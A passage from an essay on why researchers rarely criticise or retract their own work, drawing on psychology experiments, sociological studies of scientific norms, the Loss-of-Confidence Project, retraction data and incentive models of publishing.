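Among those who did not notice, 56 per cent rejected the argument they had written minutes before. They were also fairly good at telling which arguments to reject, turning down 66 per cent of their own arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of those for right answers.

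In a second experiment, 174 people first gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then had to justify it and could change it as they did so. Most kept their answer, and they were about as likely to keep a wrong one as a right one, so writing a justification did not help them spot their mistakes. Those who did not notice the later swap rejected their own argument 58 per cent of the time (69 per cent for wrong answers and 43 per cent for right ones). These results make it unlikely that people improved in the first experiment only because they saw the problems twice.

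The main weakness is that Trouche and colleagues left out the participants who said they had noticed the swap, who made up 53 per cent of the first experiment and 46 per cent of the second. This was cautious, because only 32 and 40 per cent of these people could say which problem had been altered, so many had probably noticed nothing. But the headline figures therefore describe only about half of the participants, and that half was not random. People who had solved the problem were much more likely to say they had noticed than people who had not (64 against 41 per cent in the first experiment, and 61 against 30 per cent in the second). The remaining participants had therefore produced a higher proportion of bad arguments than the full group, and bad arguments are easier to reject.

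This distortion is small. If the analysis had contained the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole sample, the figures would have been about 53 and 54 per cent instead of 56 and 58. But nobody can work out from the published figures how those who noticed the trick would have behaved if it had fooled them. People who recognize their own argument may have thought harder about it to begin with, and might have accepted it from a stranger too.

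Participants also thought that they had given the other answer, and some may have kept it to stay consistent. That would not explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, so they must have been judging the arguments to some extent. But it makes 56 per cent a poor estimate of how often people would reject their own arguments if they had no answer to defend. A researcher has also usually worked on an idea for months, while these participants spent about ten minutes on the whole task and were paid 70 cents. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can see flaws in an argument that they missed when they wrote it, but much weaker evidence of how many flaws a researcher misses.

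### Is reasoning meant for persuading other people?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), proposed that this is how reasoning is supposed to work. In their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to give and weigh reasons in order to persuade others and to avoid being misled by them. Someone who wants to persuade needs arguments for their own side. The first argument need not be very good, because in ordinary conversation the listener will say what is wrong with it, and the speaker can then offer a better one. Working out every objection in advance would be wasted effort. Listeners, however, have good reason to be careful, since accepting a bad argument can harm them.

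If this is right, an author working alone is using reasoning in a situation it does not suit. Mercier and Heintz, who apply the theory to science, give two explanations for why scientists sometimes reason so well alone, as Newton, Darwin and Einstein did. Weak arguments harm scientists more than they harm other people, because journals reject papers and reputations suffer. Scientists also share so much training that each can predict fairly well what the others will object to. Newton checked the arguments of his *Principia* with great care because he knew how closely his peers would examine them. His notes on alchemy, which he did not mean to publish, contain vague allegories.

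Mercier and Heintz also show how clever people can use methodological arguments to defend their beliefs. The chemist Linus Pauling believed that vitamin C could treat cancer. After a widely publicized clinical trial found no benefit, he published a mathematical model of what a sound cancer trial requires, and that trial was the only one that failed to meet the requirements. But bias can also lead to a correct conclusion. In a 1913 paper on the charge of the electron, Robert Millikan reported only 58 of his 140 observations of oil drops. His belief that there was a smallest unit of charge guided the selection, and that belief was correct.

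The theory may explain too much. It attributes careless reasoning to saving effort and careful reasoning to anticipating an audience, so it can account for either. Evidence that people reason just as carefully when nobody will ever see the result would weaken it. The comparison of Newton's two kinds of writing bears on this question, but it is only an anecdote about one man. The claim that reasoning evolved for persuasion is also hard to test. Good objections to one's own idea are difficult to think of whatever reasoning evolved for, so people's laziness about their own arguments does not show that it evolved to persuade.

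Another objection, more important for research, is that the theory describes people as good judges of other people's arguments, yet most of Mahoney's referees who liked the results of a stranger's paper missed a plain mistake in it. Trouche and colleagues answer that people judge an argument carefully mainly when they disagree with its conclusion. If so, a colleague who shares the author's theory may be little better at finding its flaws than the author is, because both agree with the conclusion.

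### What an author can do about it

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested whether people can correct these biases by trying to be fair. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. They rated the study that agreed with them as better and became more convinced of what they already believed. Asking students to be as objective as possible made little difference. The bias disappeared among other students, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

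This is the best-supported of the individual remedies. Other teams have found that similar instructions help with other errors, though mostly in new experiments on the same idea, not exact repeats. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000), for instance, asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing someone else's suggested price. Experts who first gave reasons why that price might be wrong were less influenced by it. But Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that the method can backfire. People who had to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently thought it more inevitable than people who had to list only two. Apparently they found it hard to think of ten and inferred that few existed.

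Considering the opposite works best when an author already has unwelcome evidence and is about to explain it away. The premortem is for people who have not yet searched for any. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has failed badly, and each member writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein invented the method and popularized it in a 2007 article for managers. The evidence for it is thin, and part of it comes from Klein himself. He relied on an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), who found that people give more explanations for an event when they treat it as certain to have happened. They did not test whether the explanations were right. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked students to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than ordinary criticism did.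 Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment did not show that students found the flaws that mattered.

Neither method gives an author missing knowledge, such as what a different stain would have shown Palmer. To find a flaw that depends on such knowledge, the author needs another person, and the easiest way to involve one is to ask a colleague to play devil's advocate.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view came up with more and better solutions to a problem than groups in which someone had been told to argue for that view. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for their original position.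 Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found that groups whose members really disagreed looked for more balanced information than groups with an appointed critic, though the appointed critic helped a little.

The advantage of sincere dissent has some independent support, at least in small groups working on short tasks. But sincere dissent is also the hardest of these remedies to arrange. An author can appoint a devil's advocate, and an organization can appoint a red team, but to get sincere dissent they have to find someone who already disagrees, and authors tend to work with people who share their views.

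## What do scientists profess about self-criticism, and what do they do?

An author who can find flaws in a proposal may not look for them, or may not report the ones they find. Many scientists would say that their profession expects authors to do both, but the best-known account of the profession's expectations is rather less demanding.

### The official code

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) tried to set out the moral rules that scientists hold one another to. Nobody had codified these rules, so he inferred them from scientists' habits, their writing about the scientific spirit, and their indignation when a colleague misbehaved. He listed four norms. Scientists should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it, treat findings as common property, and be disinterested. The fourth norm is organized skepticism, which means temporarily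 suspending judgment and examining beliefs by logic and evidence.

Merton gave organized skepticism only about a page, and did not mention scientists doubting their own results. He called it "both a methodological and an institutional mandate", and wrote mostly about the trouble it causes when scientists examine beliefs that churches, businesses or governments would prefer to protect.

Merton's remarks on disinterestedness suggest why he could leave this out. He saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He said that they absorb the norms to varying degrees and that this shapes their consciences, but he thought fraud was rare because fellow experts can check results, which exposes scientists to "rigorous policing" whatever their private motives.

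Aviles and Vertesi (2026), in *Merton Redux*, argue that many of Merton's critics misread him. From the 1970s onward, sociologists who observed laboratories found scientists clinging to their ideas and keeping their findings secret, and concluded that Merton had described science wrongly. Aviles and Vertesi argue that he was prescribing how to organize science so that it could withstand a government like Nazi Germany's. On their reading, a scientist who never doubts a favourite theory does not count against Merton's view, as long as other scientists are free to attack the theory.

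The course notes *Scientific norms and counter-norms* reproduce the sociologist Norman Storer's 1966 account of the individual scientist's duty. Storer held that scientists must publicly criticize the work of others when they think it is wrong, and must doubt their own findings as well as other people's. His wording doesn't require them to make their doubts about their own work public, so a researcher who stops believing in a finding and tells nobody has arguably complied with it.

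### The Apollo scientists

Ian Mitroff, of the University of Pittsburgh, met scientists who rejected the ideal and explained why. *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) describes his three-and-a-half-year study of 42 of the most prestigious scientists who worked on the lunar rocks. He interviewed each of them four times, between missions. Some had committed themselves to theories about the moon before the first rocks arrived, so he could ask what happened to those commitments as the samples came in.

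In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Mitroff reports that nearly all the scientists he spoke to laughed at the notion of the dispassionate, objective observer. They told him that scientists try to confirm their own theories, and that if they try to falsify any, they choose an opponent's.

They also defended this behaviour. Like the philosophers who favour partisans, one argued that many arguments would never get a hearing if nobody were biased. Another said that only a committed person would have the energy to fight the physical and bureaucratic difficulties of collecting data on the moon. Two others said that nobody listens to neutral statements, and one of them added that a scientist's public claims are "actually stronger than you believe in". William Henry Bragg had similarly defended his particle theory of X-rays in print but doubted it in a letter.

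The scientists did set limits on bias. One distinguished it from cheating, and thought that a good scientist would change a theory once the evidence against it became overwhelming. The same scientist admitted that scientists unintentionally pay less attention to unwelcome data.

Mitroff also asked the scientists who was least likely to give up a pet hypothesis because of the Apollo data, and they repeatedly named the same three colleagues. They rated the three among the most creative scientists in the programme, but also as biased, aggressive and rigid. Over three years, they saw virtually no change in the three scientists' positions. These judgements are evidence about reputations, and Mitroff notes that the three attracted envy and hostility. When the scientists scored themselves on the same scales, they came out on average as flexible, though they scored the man they considered most typical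 of the programme as rigid.

A habit becomes a counter-norm when people defend it as right. Mitroff proposed one for each official norm. His counter-norm to organized skepticism was organized dogmatism, which requires a scientist to "believe in his own findings with utter conviction" while doubting everyone else's. He did not want it to replace organized skepticism. In a passage that Davis (2007) quotes, Mitroff wrote that science would probably collapse if any one norm operated without restraint.

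He also conceded that many of the scientists' reasons might be rationalizations. He interviewed only a small group of eminent scientists, from a field full of theorists. One of them remarked that theorists need commitment to do good work but experimenters do not. The interviews show that some leading scientists will defend dogmatism as a duty, but not how many scientists in general would.

### What scientists say about themselves and their colleagues

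Melissa Anderson and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. BITSS's *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?* explains that they asked the scientists whether they agreed with Merton's norms, whether they followed them, and whether they thought other scientists did.

*Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson et al., 2007) reports that most scientists subscribe to the ideals. These ideals contrasted most sharply with how respondents thought other scientists typically behave. On average, respondents believed that their colleagues followed the counter-norms more than the norms.

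The respondents were roughly one another's colleagues, so if they had described themselves and everyone else accurately, the two descriptions would have matched. Some were probably flattering themselves, as Mitroff's flexible scientists may have done. They may also have misjudged their colleagues, because people remember one flagrant case of dogmatism more easily than years of quiet care. Because the comparison combines several norms, it does not show how large the gap is for skepticism alone.

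*Extending the Mertonian Norms* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2010) drew on focus groups and a national survey. It concluded that support for the counter-norms was "much lower than for norms", as quoted in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* (Bray and von Storch, 2014). Few of these scientists, then, endorsed in a questionnaire what Mitroff's subjects had said in conversation. This may be because the people differed, or because a questionnaire makes it easy to give the respectable answer.

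Bray and von Storch surveyed climate scientists and received 286 usable replies, from only about 7 per cent of the people they contacted. Respondents strongly agreed that scientists must publish findings that contradict their own beliefs, and none fully endorsed the opposite view. Most also said that they tried to keep their beliefs and values out of their work. In an earlier British survey by Bruce Macfarlane and a colleague, 53 per cent of academics agreed that personal beliefs and values influenced their work. Both groups may have answered truthfully, because people can try to keep their beliefs out of their work and fail.

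Support for skepticism looks weaker when scientists are asked about specific practices. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* reports that only a small majority showed commitment to organized skepticism. *Why researchers cut corners* describes another survey, on how researchers ought to behave, in which answers about skepticism grouped together statistically as one recognizable ideal, while those about disinterestedness did not. Scientists seem to share an idea of what skepticism is, but a sizeable minority do not support it in practice.

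### Two fields with different habits

How much self-criticism scientists practise may depend more on their working conditions than on the ideals they endorse. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, with molecular biologists, having spent years observing both groups at work.

The physicists spent much of their time studying their own equipment and its errors. The parts of a particle detector age and drift, the detector misses some particles, and other processes can produce signals that look like the one the physicists want. They therefore calibrated the detector, simulated how it should respond, and estimated how far each imperfection might have shifted the result. They considered a measurement almost meaningless without such an estimate. Knorr Cetina called what they gained "negative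 knowledge", meaning knowledge of the limits of what they could know and of what interferes with it.

When a procedure failed in the molecular biology laboratory that Knorr Cetina studied, the biologists usually varied it and tried again until something worked, rather than stopping to find out why. She compared this to natural selection, with the biologists producing variations and keeping the ones that worked in the experiment.

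Both habits make sense in the fields where they arose. A biologist can often repeat a procedure within days, so investigating one failure may take longer than trying five alternatives. The physicists' detector took many years and a great deal of money to build, and nobody could easily build another to check it. Partisans rely partly on inexpensive testing by outsiders, which was largely unavailable here, so the collaboration had to do more of the checking itself. Hundreds of people also shared the credit for each result, so a physicist who found a mistake in the analysis was rarely attacking one person's achievement.

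Knorr Cetina observed only a few groups, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and biology has changed a lot since. The physicists' routine also covers some kinds of error better than others. They used it to check the detector and the analysis, and a physicist can be scrupulous about both while remaining as attached to a theory as any of Mitroff's three scientists.

### Thirteen statements

In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which followed Dana Carney's public statement, Rohrer and colleagues asked psychologists for public statements about their own papers that had reported a new empirical finding. The author had to have lost confidence in the main result, mainly because of problems with theory or method, and had to take responsibility for the errors. Authors who had lost confidence only because others could not replicate their work did not qualify.

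The project's website drew about 4,700 page views. The project received six statements between December 2017 and July 2018, and seven more after the organizers posted a draft of their paper and reopened the call. Two of the 13 statements came from the organizers. Other scientists had cited the 13 papers discussed in the statements 1,559 times, and one paper accounted for 740 of those citations.

Seven statements described some form of p-hacking, which means running or reporting analyses selectively so that a chance result looks significant. Stefan Schmukle, for example, had tested whether the relative length of men's fingers was related to how masculine they implicitly felt. He had two measures of each, and only one of the four combinations was significant. He reported only that one because, at the time, he could think of good reasons why those two measures were the best. If there is no real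 relationship, four independent tests have a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result, compared with 5 per cent for a single test. Schmukle's measures overlapped, so his risk was somewhat lower, but his readers could not know that he had run other tests.

Richard Lucas excluded some participants because they seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still finds that explanation compelling, but he would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as he hoped. Mahoney found the same uneven checking among journal referees.

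Christopher Chabris recounted that, for a 1992 paper on 16 chess masters, he and his co-author tried several rules for discarding unusual data and chose an uncommon one that supported their hypothesis. When a reviewer asked for about ten more analyses, the two refused and told the editor that so many analyses would make the p-values invalid. The same objection applied to their own trials of different rules.

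Other authors had made plain mistakes. Julia Strand had reported that a moving circle on a screen made speech less tiring to follow. While trying to extend the work, she discovered that her program had delayed the timer whenever the circle was absent, which produced the whole effect. Outsiders found some of the other errors. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had made their data and code public, and a colleague who wanted to use them in a workshop noticed a fault in the statistical model. Correcting it made their main result non-significant, and they asked the journal to retract the paper.

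### How many researchers keep quiet?

Thirteen statements could mean that few psychologists have anything to confess, or that few are willing to confess. To find out which, Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous online survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44 per cent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14 per cent were not sure.

Those who had lost confidence then described the case for which they felt most responsible. Of these, 56 per cent attributed the loss of confidence to a mistake or poor judgment by the research team, and 28 per cent took primary responsibility. The most common reason, which 52 per cent gave, was a questionable research practice such as p-hacking or selective reporting. Only 17 per cent, about two dozen people, had made their loss of confidence public, mostly in a later paper, a talk or a social media post,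 where someone reading the original article would not see it.

The others gave these reasons for not going public, and could choose more than one:

| Reason for silence | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had not attracted much attention | 46% |
| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
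| Worried how others would see it | 24% |

These 316 people do not represent researchers in general. Rohrer and colleagues advertised the survey on Twitter and in online groups, some of them for people interested in research methods. Such people may be quicker than most to recognize a flaw in their old work, and researchers who had a flaw to report may have been more willing to take part. The share among all researchers could well be lower than 44 per cent.

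The figure is also a share of researchers, not of findings. If a researcher has published 20 findings and has a 3 per cent chance of losing confidence in each, the chance of losing confidence in at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. A survey result of 44 per cent is therefore compatible with researchers still believing nearly everything they have published. Even a low rate would affect many articles, however. Rohrer and colleagues suppose that a third of the more than one million articles published each year report empirical research, and that 1 per cent of those lose their authors' confidence, which would be more than 3,000 articles a year.

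The survey's strongest evidence is the contrast between private doubt and public disclosure. About 12 per cent of respondents (about 38 people) described a loss of confidence that met the project's strict conditions for a statement. This is nearly three times the number of statements the project received from all of psychology. Some of the 38 may never have heard of the project, and others may have worked in other fields, but a shortage of eligible cases cannot explain why the project received so few statements.

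Uncertainty, the most common reason for silence, can be a proper one, because an author who renounces a true finding also misleads people. But authors rarely wait until they are certain before they publish a finding. An author who published on the strength of one result just under the .05 cut-off, and who now waits for proof that it was wrong, demands much more evidence to withdraw the claim than it took to make it. The author could publish the doubt as a doubt, though a quarter of those who stayed silent said they had no suitable place to do so.

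Worry about how others would react came last in the table. It may matter more than that, since people do not always admit to fear, even anonymously, and "not sure enough" is a more comfortable answer.

### Retractions and limitations

Retraction is the most formal way to withdraw a published claim. Elizabeth Wager and Peter Williams (2011) examined 312 retractions of medical papers from 1988 to 2008 and found that the papers' own authors had issued 63 per cent of them. About 40 per cent of the notices gave honest error or irreproducible findings as the reason. Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall (2012) counted 2,047 retractions in biomedicine and attributed two-thirds to misconduct and only about a fifth to error. They also consulted sources such as reports of official investigations, and sometimes found misconduct where the retraction notice had suggested none.

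Recent totals are an even worse guide to self-correction. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, but a single publisher, Hindawi, accounted for over 8,000 of them, after investigations into manipulated peer review. Publishers and outside sleuths brought about these retractions, so they don't measure how often honest authors withdraw a mistaken claim. Even when authors issue a retraction notice themselves, someone else may have found the error, as the case of Jones and DeBruine shows.

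Authors can also admit weaknesses in the original paper, before anyone has relied on it. John Ioannidis (2007) found that only 17 per cent of 400 papers from leading journals used any word for a limitation when discussing their own work. Gerben ter Riet and colleagues (2013) read 300 biomedical papers more closely and found that 73 per cent acknowledged at least one limitation, typically about three. These results show that the proportion depends heavily on the field and on what counts as an admission. They do not measure progress between the two studies, because the samples came from different journals.

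In 2022 leading conferences in computational linguistics began to reject papers without a section on limitations, and since 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has asked authors in a checklist whether they describe the limitations of their work. Requiring a limitations section can ensure that nearly every paper has one, but authors still choose what goes into it. They can admit a limitation that does the paper little harm, such as having tested only English texts, and leave out a much more damaging one, such as an unfair comparison behind their main claim.

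One of the 13 loss-of-confidence statements describes the kind of weakness that authors tend to leave out. Rebecca Willén interviewed criminals who gave true and false statements, then rated those statements herself, knowing which were true. A second person, who did not know, came to different conclusions. Her paper did not disclose that her knowledge might explain the difference. Only someone involved in the study could have told readers this, so a reviewer checking whether the paper had a limitations section would not have noticed anything missing.

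### Do other scientists take notice?

Merton relied on the community to be skeptical, so an author's silence might do little harm if colleagues reacted promptly to contrary evidence. Citations are a rough test of whether they do. Felix Schafmeister (2021) examined 95 studies that a large project had tried to replicate, and found little sign that the results of the replications changed how often other scientists cited the originals. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that after a study failed to replicate, only 12 per cent of new citations to it acknowledged the failure.

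Because an article can cite a finding without endorsing it, Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) read the articles citing four well-known psychology findings that multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. After the replications, favourable citations declined slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited the original study did not cite the replication. Among those that cited both and still favoured the original, about half offered some defence of it, which is a legitimate form of disagreement but was much less common than ignoring the replication.

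A correction can go unnoticed even when the original authors endorse it. In 2013 Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser ("emperor"), were more likely to be managers. Uri Simonsohn found that their analysis had not properly accounted for how common each name was. The effect vanished once this was corrected, and the three published a joint commentary in 2014. Rohrer and colleagues report that in January 2018 a major German weekly still presented the original finding as fact. The journalist published a correction within a month of learning about the commentary, which she would have found earlier if the two papers had been visibly linked.

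### One funeral at a time

If authors seldom recant and colleagues are slow to notice, Max Planck may have been right that new truths gain acceptance only when their opponents die. People often conflate two claims in his remark, that established scientists do not change their minds and that a field moves on when they are gone.

The evidence that older scientists are more resistant to new theories is weak. David Hull, the philosopher who thought scientists rarely refute their own hypotheses, tested the idea with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond in 1978. They looked at which British scientists had accepted the evolution of species ten years after Darwin published his theory. Older scientists were somewhat more resistant, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation.

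Alex McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) asked psychologists how large certain effects were before and after four big replication projects. The psychologists changed their minds in response to the results about as much as they had predicted they would, but less than they should have if they fully trusted the replications. Those with a personal stake in an effect did not appear to change their minds less than the others. However, the psychologists were giving their opinions in a survey, and the loss-of-confidence survey shows that researchers can change their minds without telling the people who read the original paper.

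Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) tested the second claim. Among nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists in the United States, they identified 452 who had died while still active in research. They compared these scientists' fields after the deaths with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived. The dead scientists' former collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with them published about 8.6 per cent more, and this additional work was unusually likely to be highly cited. Many of its authors were new to the field, and they drew on different earlier research.

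Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had mostly chosen not to challenge a star in the star's own field. Few of the stars had been editing journals or sitting on funding panels when they died, so most could not have used those positions to keep rivals out. Newcomers were slower to enter when the star's collaborators formed a close-knit group or held influential positions themselves.

This supports part of what Planck said, since a leader's death seems to open a field to new people and ideas. But Azoulay and colleagues did not measure whether the dead scientists had been wrong, or whether they had refused to admit it. Even a scrupulously self-critical leader might discourage competitors by being very good at their work.

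## What does a researcher gain or lose by exposing an error?

Researchers who keep quiet about a flaw in their own work may be responding sensibly to their incentives. Universities and funders reward published papers, but they cannot reward an author who checked a result, found it wrong and threw it away, because they never hear about it.

### Is it worth checking?

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, so every month of checking increases the risk of losing that credit. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that a rival will publish the same result, an author who spends three months on extra checks has a 14 per cent chance of coming second.

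Journals also prefer results that are new and positive. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) note in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that a leading psychology journal had until recently refused to publish failed attempts to replicate its own papers. An author who rechecks a positive result and finds it negative may have nothing left to publish. Meanwhile, young researchers need more papers than before to get hired. France's national research organization hired evolutionary biologists with an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

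A simple calculation with invented numbers combines these pressures. An author is about to publish a claim that is wrong with probability p. Checking the claim takes effort c and reveals any error, in which case the author drops the claim. Publishing it gains the author R. If the published claim is wrong, someone else exposes the error with probability q, and the author then loses L.

- An author who publishes without checking can expect R − pqL.
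- An author who checks first can expect (1 − p)R − c.

Checking is the better choice only if p(qL − R) > c. Let p = 0.3, c = 1, R = 10 and L = 30. If outsiders expose one wrong claim in five (q = 0.2), an author who doesn't check has an expected gain of 8.2, compared with 6 for an author who does. Checking becomes the better choice when q exceeds 0.44. The table shows how this threshold changes when one of the other values changes and the rest stay fixed.

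| Change to the example | Checking pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Checking costs nothing | 0.33 |
| Exposure costs twice as much (L = 60) | 0.22 |
| The paper is worth twice as much (R = 20) | 0.78 |
| A journal will publish the failed result for half the credit | 0.28 |
| Only 5 per cent of such claims are wrong (p = 0.05) | Never pays |

Even when checking a claim takes no effort, the author benefits from it only if outsiders expose at least a third of wrong claims, because the check may reveal an error that sinks the paper. The temptation to skip the check is greatest when the paper is most valuable to the author, although a striking claim also attracts more critics, which makes an error more likely to be exposed.

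Nobody knows the value of q. Smaldino and McElreath cite a 2012 estimate that less than 1 per cent of psychological research is ever replicated. Retraction is rare too. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* reports that 2.8 per cent of the most-cited scientists in the United States have had a paper retracted. Neither figure measures the chance that someone will expose a given error, because critics concentrate on prominent papers and can find mistakes without repeating a study, and many papers may contain no serious error to expose. Even so, outsiders probably catch far fewer than 44 per cent of wrong claims.

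The calculation leaves out conscience. Suppose guilt over having published a false claim leaves the author worse off by g, whether or not anyone finds out. If q is 0.1, checking is worthwhile only if g is more than 10.3, so the author must mind being wrong slightly more than they value the paper, as many scientists probably do.

It also leaves out the value of a reputation for care. If colleagues gave a correct paper extra credit because its author had checked it, 4.4 on top of the usual 10 would be enough at the same q. But they can rarely see how hard an author looked for flaws, so they can give this credit only to people whose work has held up over many years. Authors who plan to build on their own finding have a more immediate reason to check it, since an error would waste their next project too.

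### Publishing too soon

Philip Kitcher's ambitious chemists divided their work sensibly because each wanted a prize. The philosopher Remco Heesen argues that the same ambition makes scientists publish too soon. In the model that Heesen (2018) presents in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, a scientist chooses how likely a result must be to hold up among colleagues before she publishes it. Call this probability r. He makes six assumptions:

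1. Aiming for a higher r takes longer.
2. As r rises, each further improvement slows the scientist down more than the one before.
3. No amount of work makes a result certain.
4. Journals accept some wrong results, and they accept at least some correct ones.
5. Correct results earn credit and benefit society.
6. A correct result earns credit in proportion to its benefit, but a wrong one earns more credit than its value to society warrants.

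From these he proves that a scientist who wants only credit will never aim for a higher r than is best for society, and will normally aim for a lower one.

In one of Heesen's examples, a scientist who works on each study until its result has probability r of being correct completes 1 − r² studies per unit of time. Suppose also that journals accept wrong results half as often as correct ones, that a published error earns her half the credit of a correct result, and that it does half as much harm as a correct result does good. Society benefits most if she stops at r = 0.65, but she earns the most credit by stopping at 0.48. Stopping at 0.48 lets her finish a third more studies and earn about 10 per cent more credit, but she does about 18 per cent less net good.

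Even the value of r that is best for society is well below 1. Becoming certain of a result would take forever, so a scientist who cared only about the public good would still publish some errors.

The model contains no bias towards positive results, so the problem would remain even if journals published every negative finding. It would disappear if journals never accepted a wrong result, but stricter reviewers would probably also reject more good papers. Heesen doubts that abolishing prepublication peer review would help, because scientists would still have to decide quickly what to read and cite. Telling hiring committees which of a candidate's results others have refuted would narrow the gap.

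Real scientists want things besides credit. Heesen answers that those who rush are still more likely to succeed, so we should expect rushing to spread.

### How careless methods spread

Smaldino and McElreath simulated this kind of spread. In their model nobody cheats or even responds to incentives. A hundred laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each lab detects 80 per cent of the true ones. Labs differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives, which are results that support a false hypothesis. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

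The model's formulas give the following output for a lab over 1,000 rounds, if it tests only new hypotheses:

| Effort (1 to 100) | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

The most careless lab publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the careful one. It even makes more true discoveries, though readers cannot tell them from its false ones.

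After each round, one lab closes, usually an old one. The most successful of ten labs picked at random then founds a new lab, which copies the parent lab's methods with occasional small changes. Effort fell steadily over the generations, and the share of false findings rose.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, on terms that favored it. Journals published every replication, and each one earned a lab half as much credit as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost as much credit as 100 new findings would earn. Effort still collapsed, and when half of all studies were replications, it fell more slowly but ended up just as low.

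A simpler version of the model suggests why. With enough replication, careful labs did better than careless ones on average, but a few careless labs escaped detection by luck and outscored everyone else. Because the top scorer in each group of ten founds the new lab, these few can determine the next generation's methods.

The pessimistic result therefore depends partly on winner-take-all competition. Careful methods might survive in a field that gave jobs to people with good but not spectacular records. Smaldino and McElreath themselves say plenty of good science exists, and that hiring committees that judge quality may be able to offset the pressure to publish.

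Their real-world evidence is suggestive. They collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences published between 1960 and 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over time, although methodologists kept asking for larger samples. Careless methods may have persisted because they help careers, but ignorance or lack of money could also be the reason.

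### What owning up costs

An author who discovers an error after publication faces a different choice, because the paper has already earned its credit. Admitting the error brings some loss, D. Staying silent brings an expected loss of qL, where q is the chance that someone else exposes the error and L is the loss if they do. If L is 30 and q is 0.1, the expected loss from silence is 3, so a selfish author should admit the error only if D is less than 3.

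Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, estimated both losses in citations. For 667 retracted papers, they tracked citations to the authors' earlier work, none of which had been retracted. They compared each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had a similar citation history before the retraction.

Lu and colleagues found that after a paper was retracted, citations to each of its authors' earlier papers fell by 6.9 per cent on average if someone else had reported the problem, and by 12.5 per cent after five years or more. Authors had about 26 earlier papers each, so these losses added up to 2.4 citations a year, compared with 2.9 for the retracted paper. If the authors had reported the error themselves, the study found no significant loss of citations to their earlier work. The retracted papers lost more than 80 per cent of their citations whoever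 reported the problem.

Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger (2017) found that a retraction reduced citations to an academic life scientist's earlier papers by about 10 per cent on average. Eminent scientists suffered more than others when the cause was misconduct, but not when it was an honest mistake. In a study of retracted team papers, however, Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues (2019) found that eminent members of the team lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent members lost many.

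An accusation may do less damage than a retraction. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* found no significant fall in citations to scholars accused of scientific misconduct, although its estimates do not rule out a moderate one. Retraction does not remove all the credit for a paper either. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) examined a sample of more than 3,000 retracted papers and found that their citations dropped from about five a year to two, while those of comparable papers rose from four to five. This fits Heesen's assumption that wrong results earn more credit than they deserve.

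Besides citations, researchers worry about what colleagues will think of them. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists, to imagine that a large replication of a finding had failed. Some imagined that the finding was their own and predicted how other scientists would judge them. Others imagined that it was someone else's and said how they would judge that person. In each group, half read that the original researcher had written online that they seemed to have been wrong, and half read that the researcher still believed in the effect.

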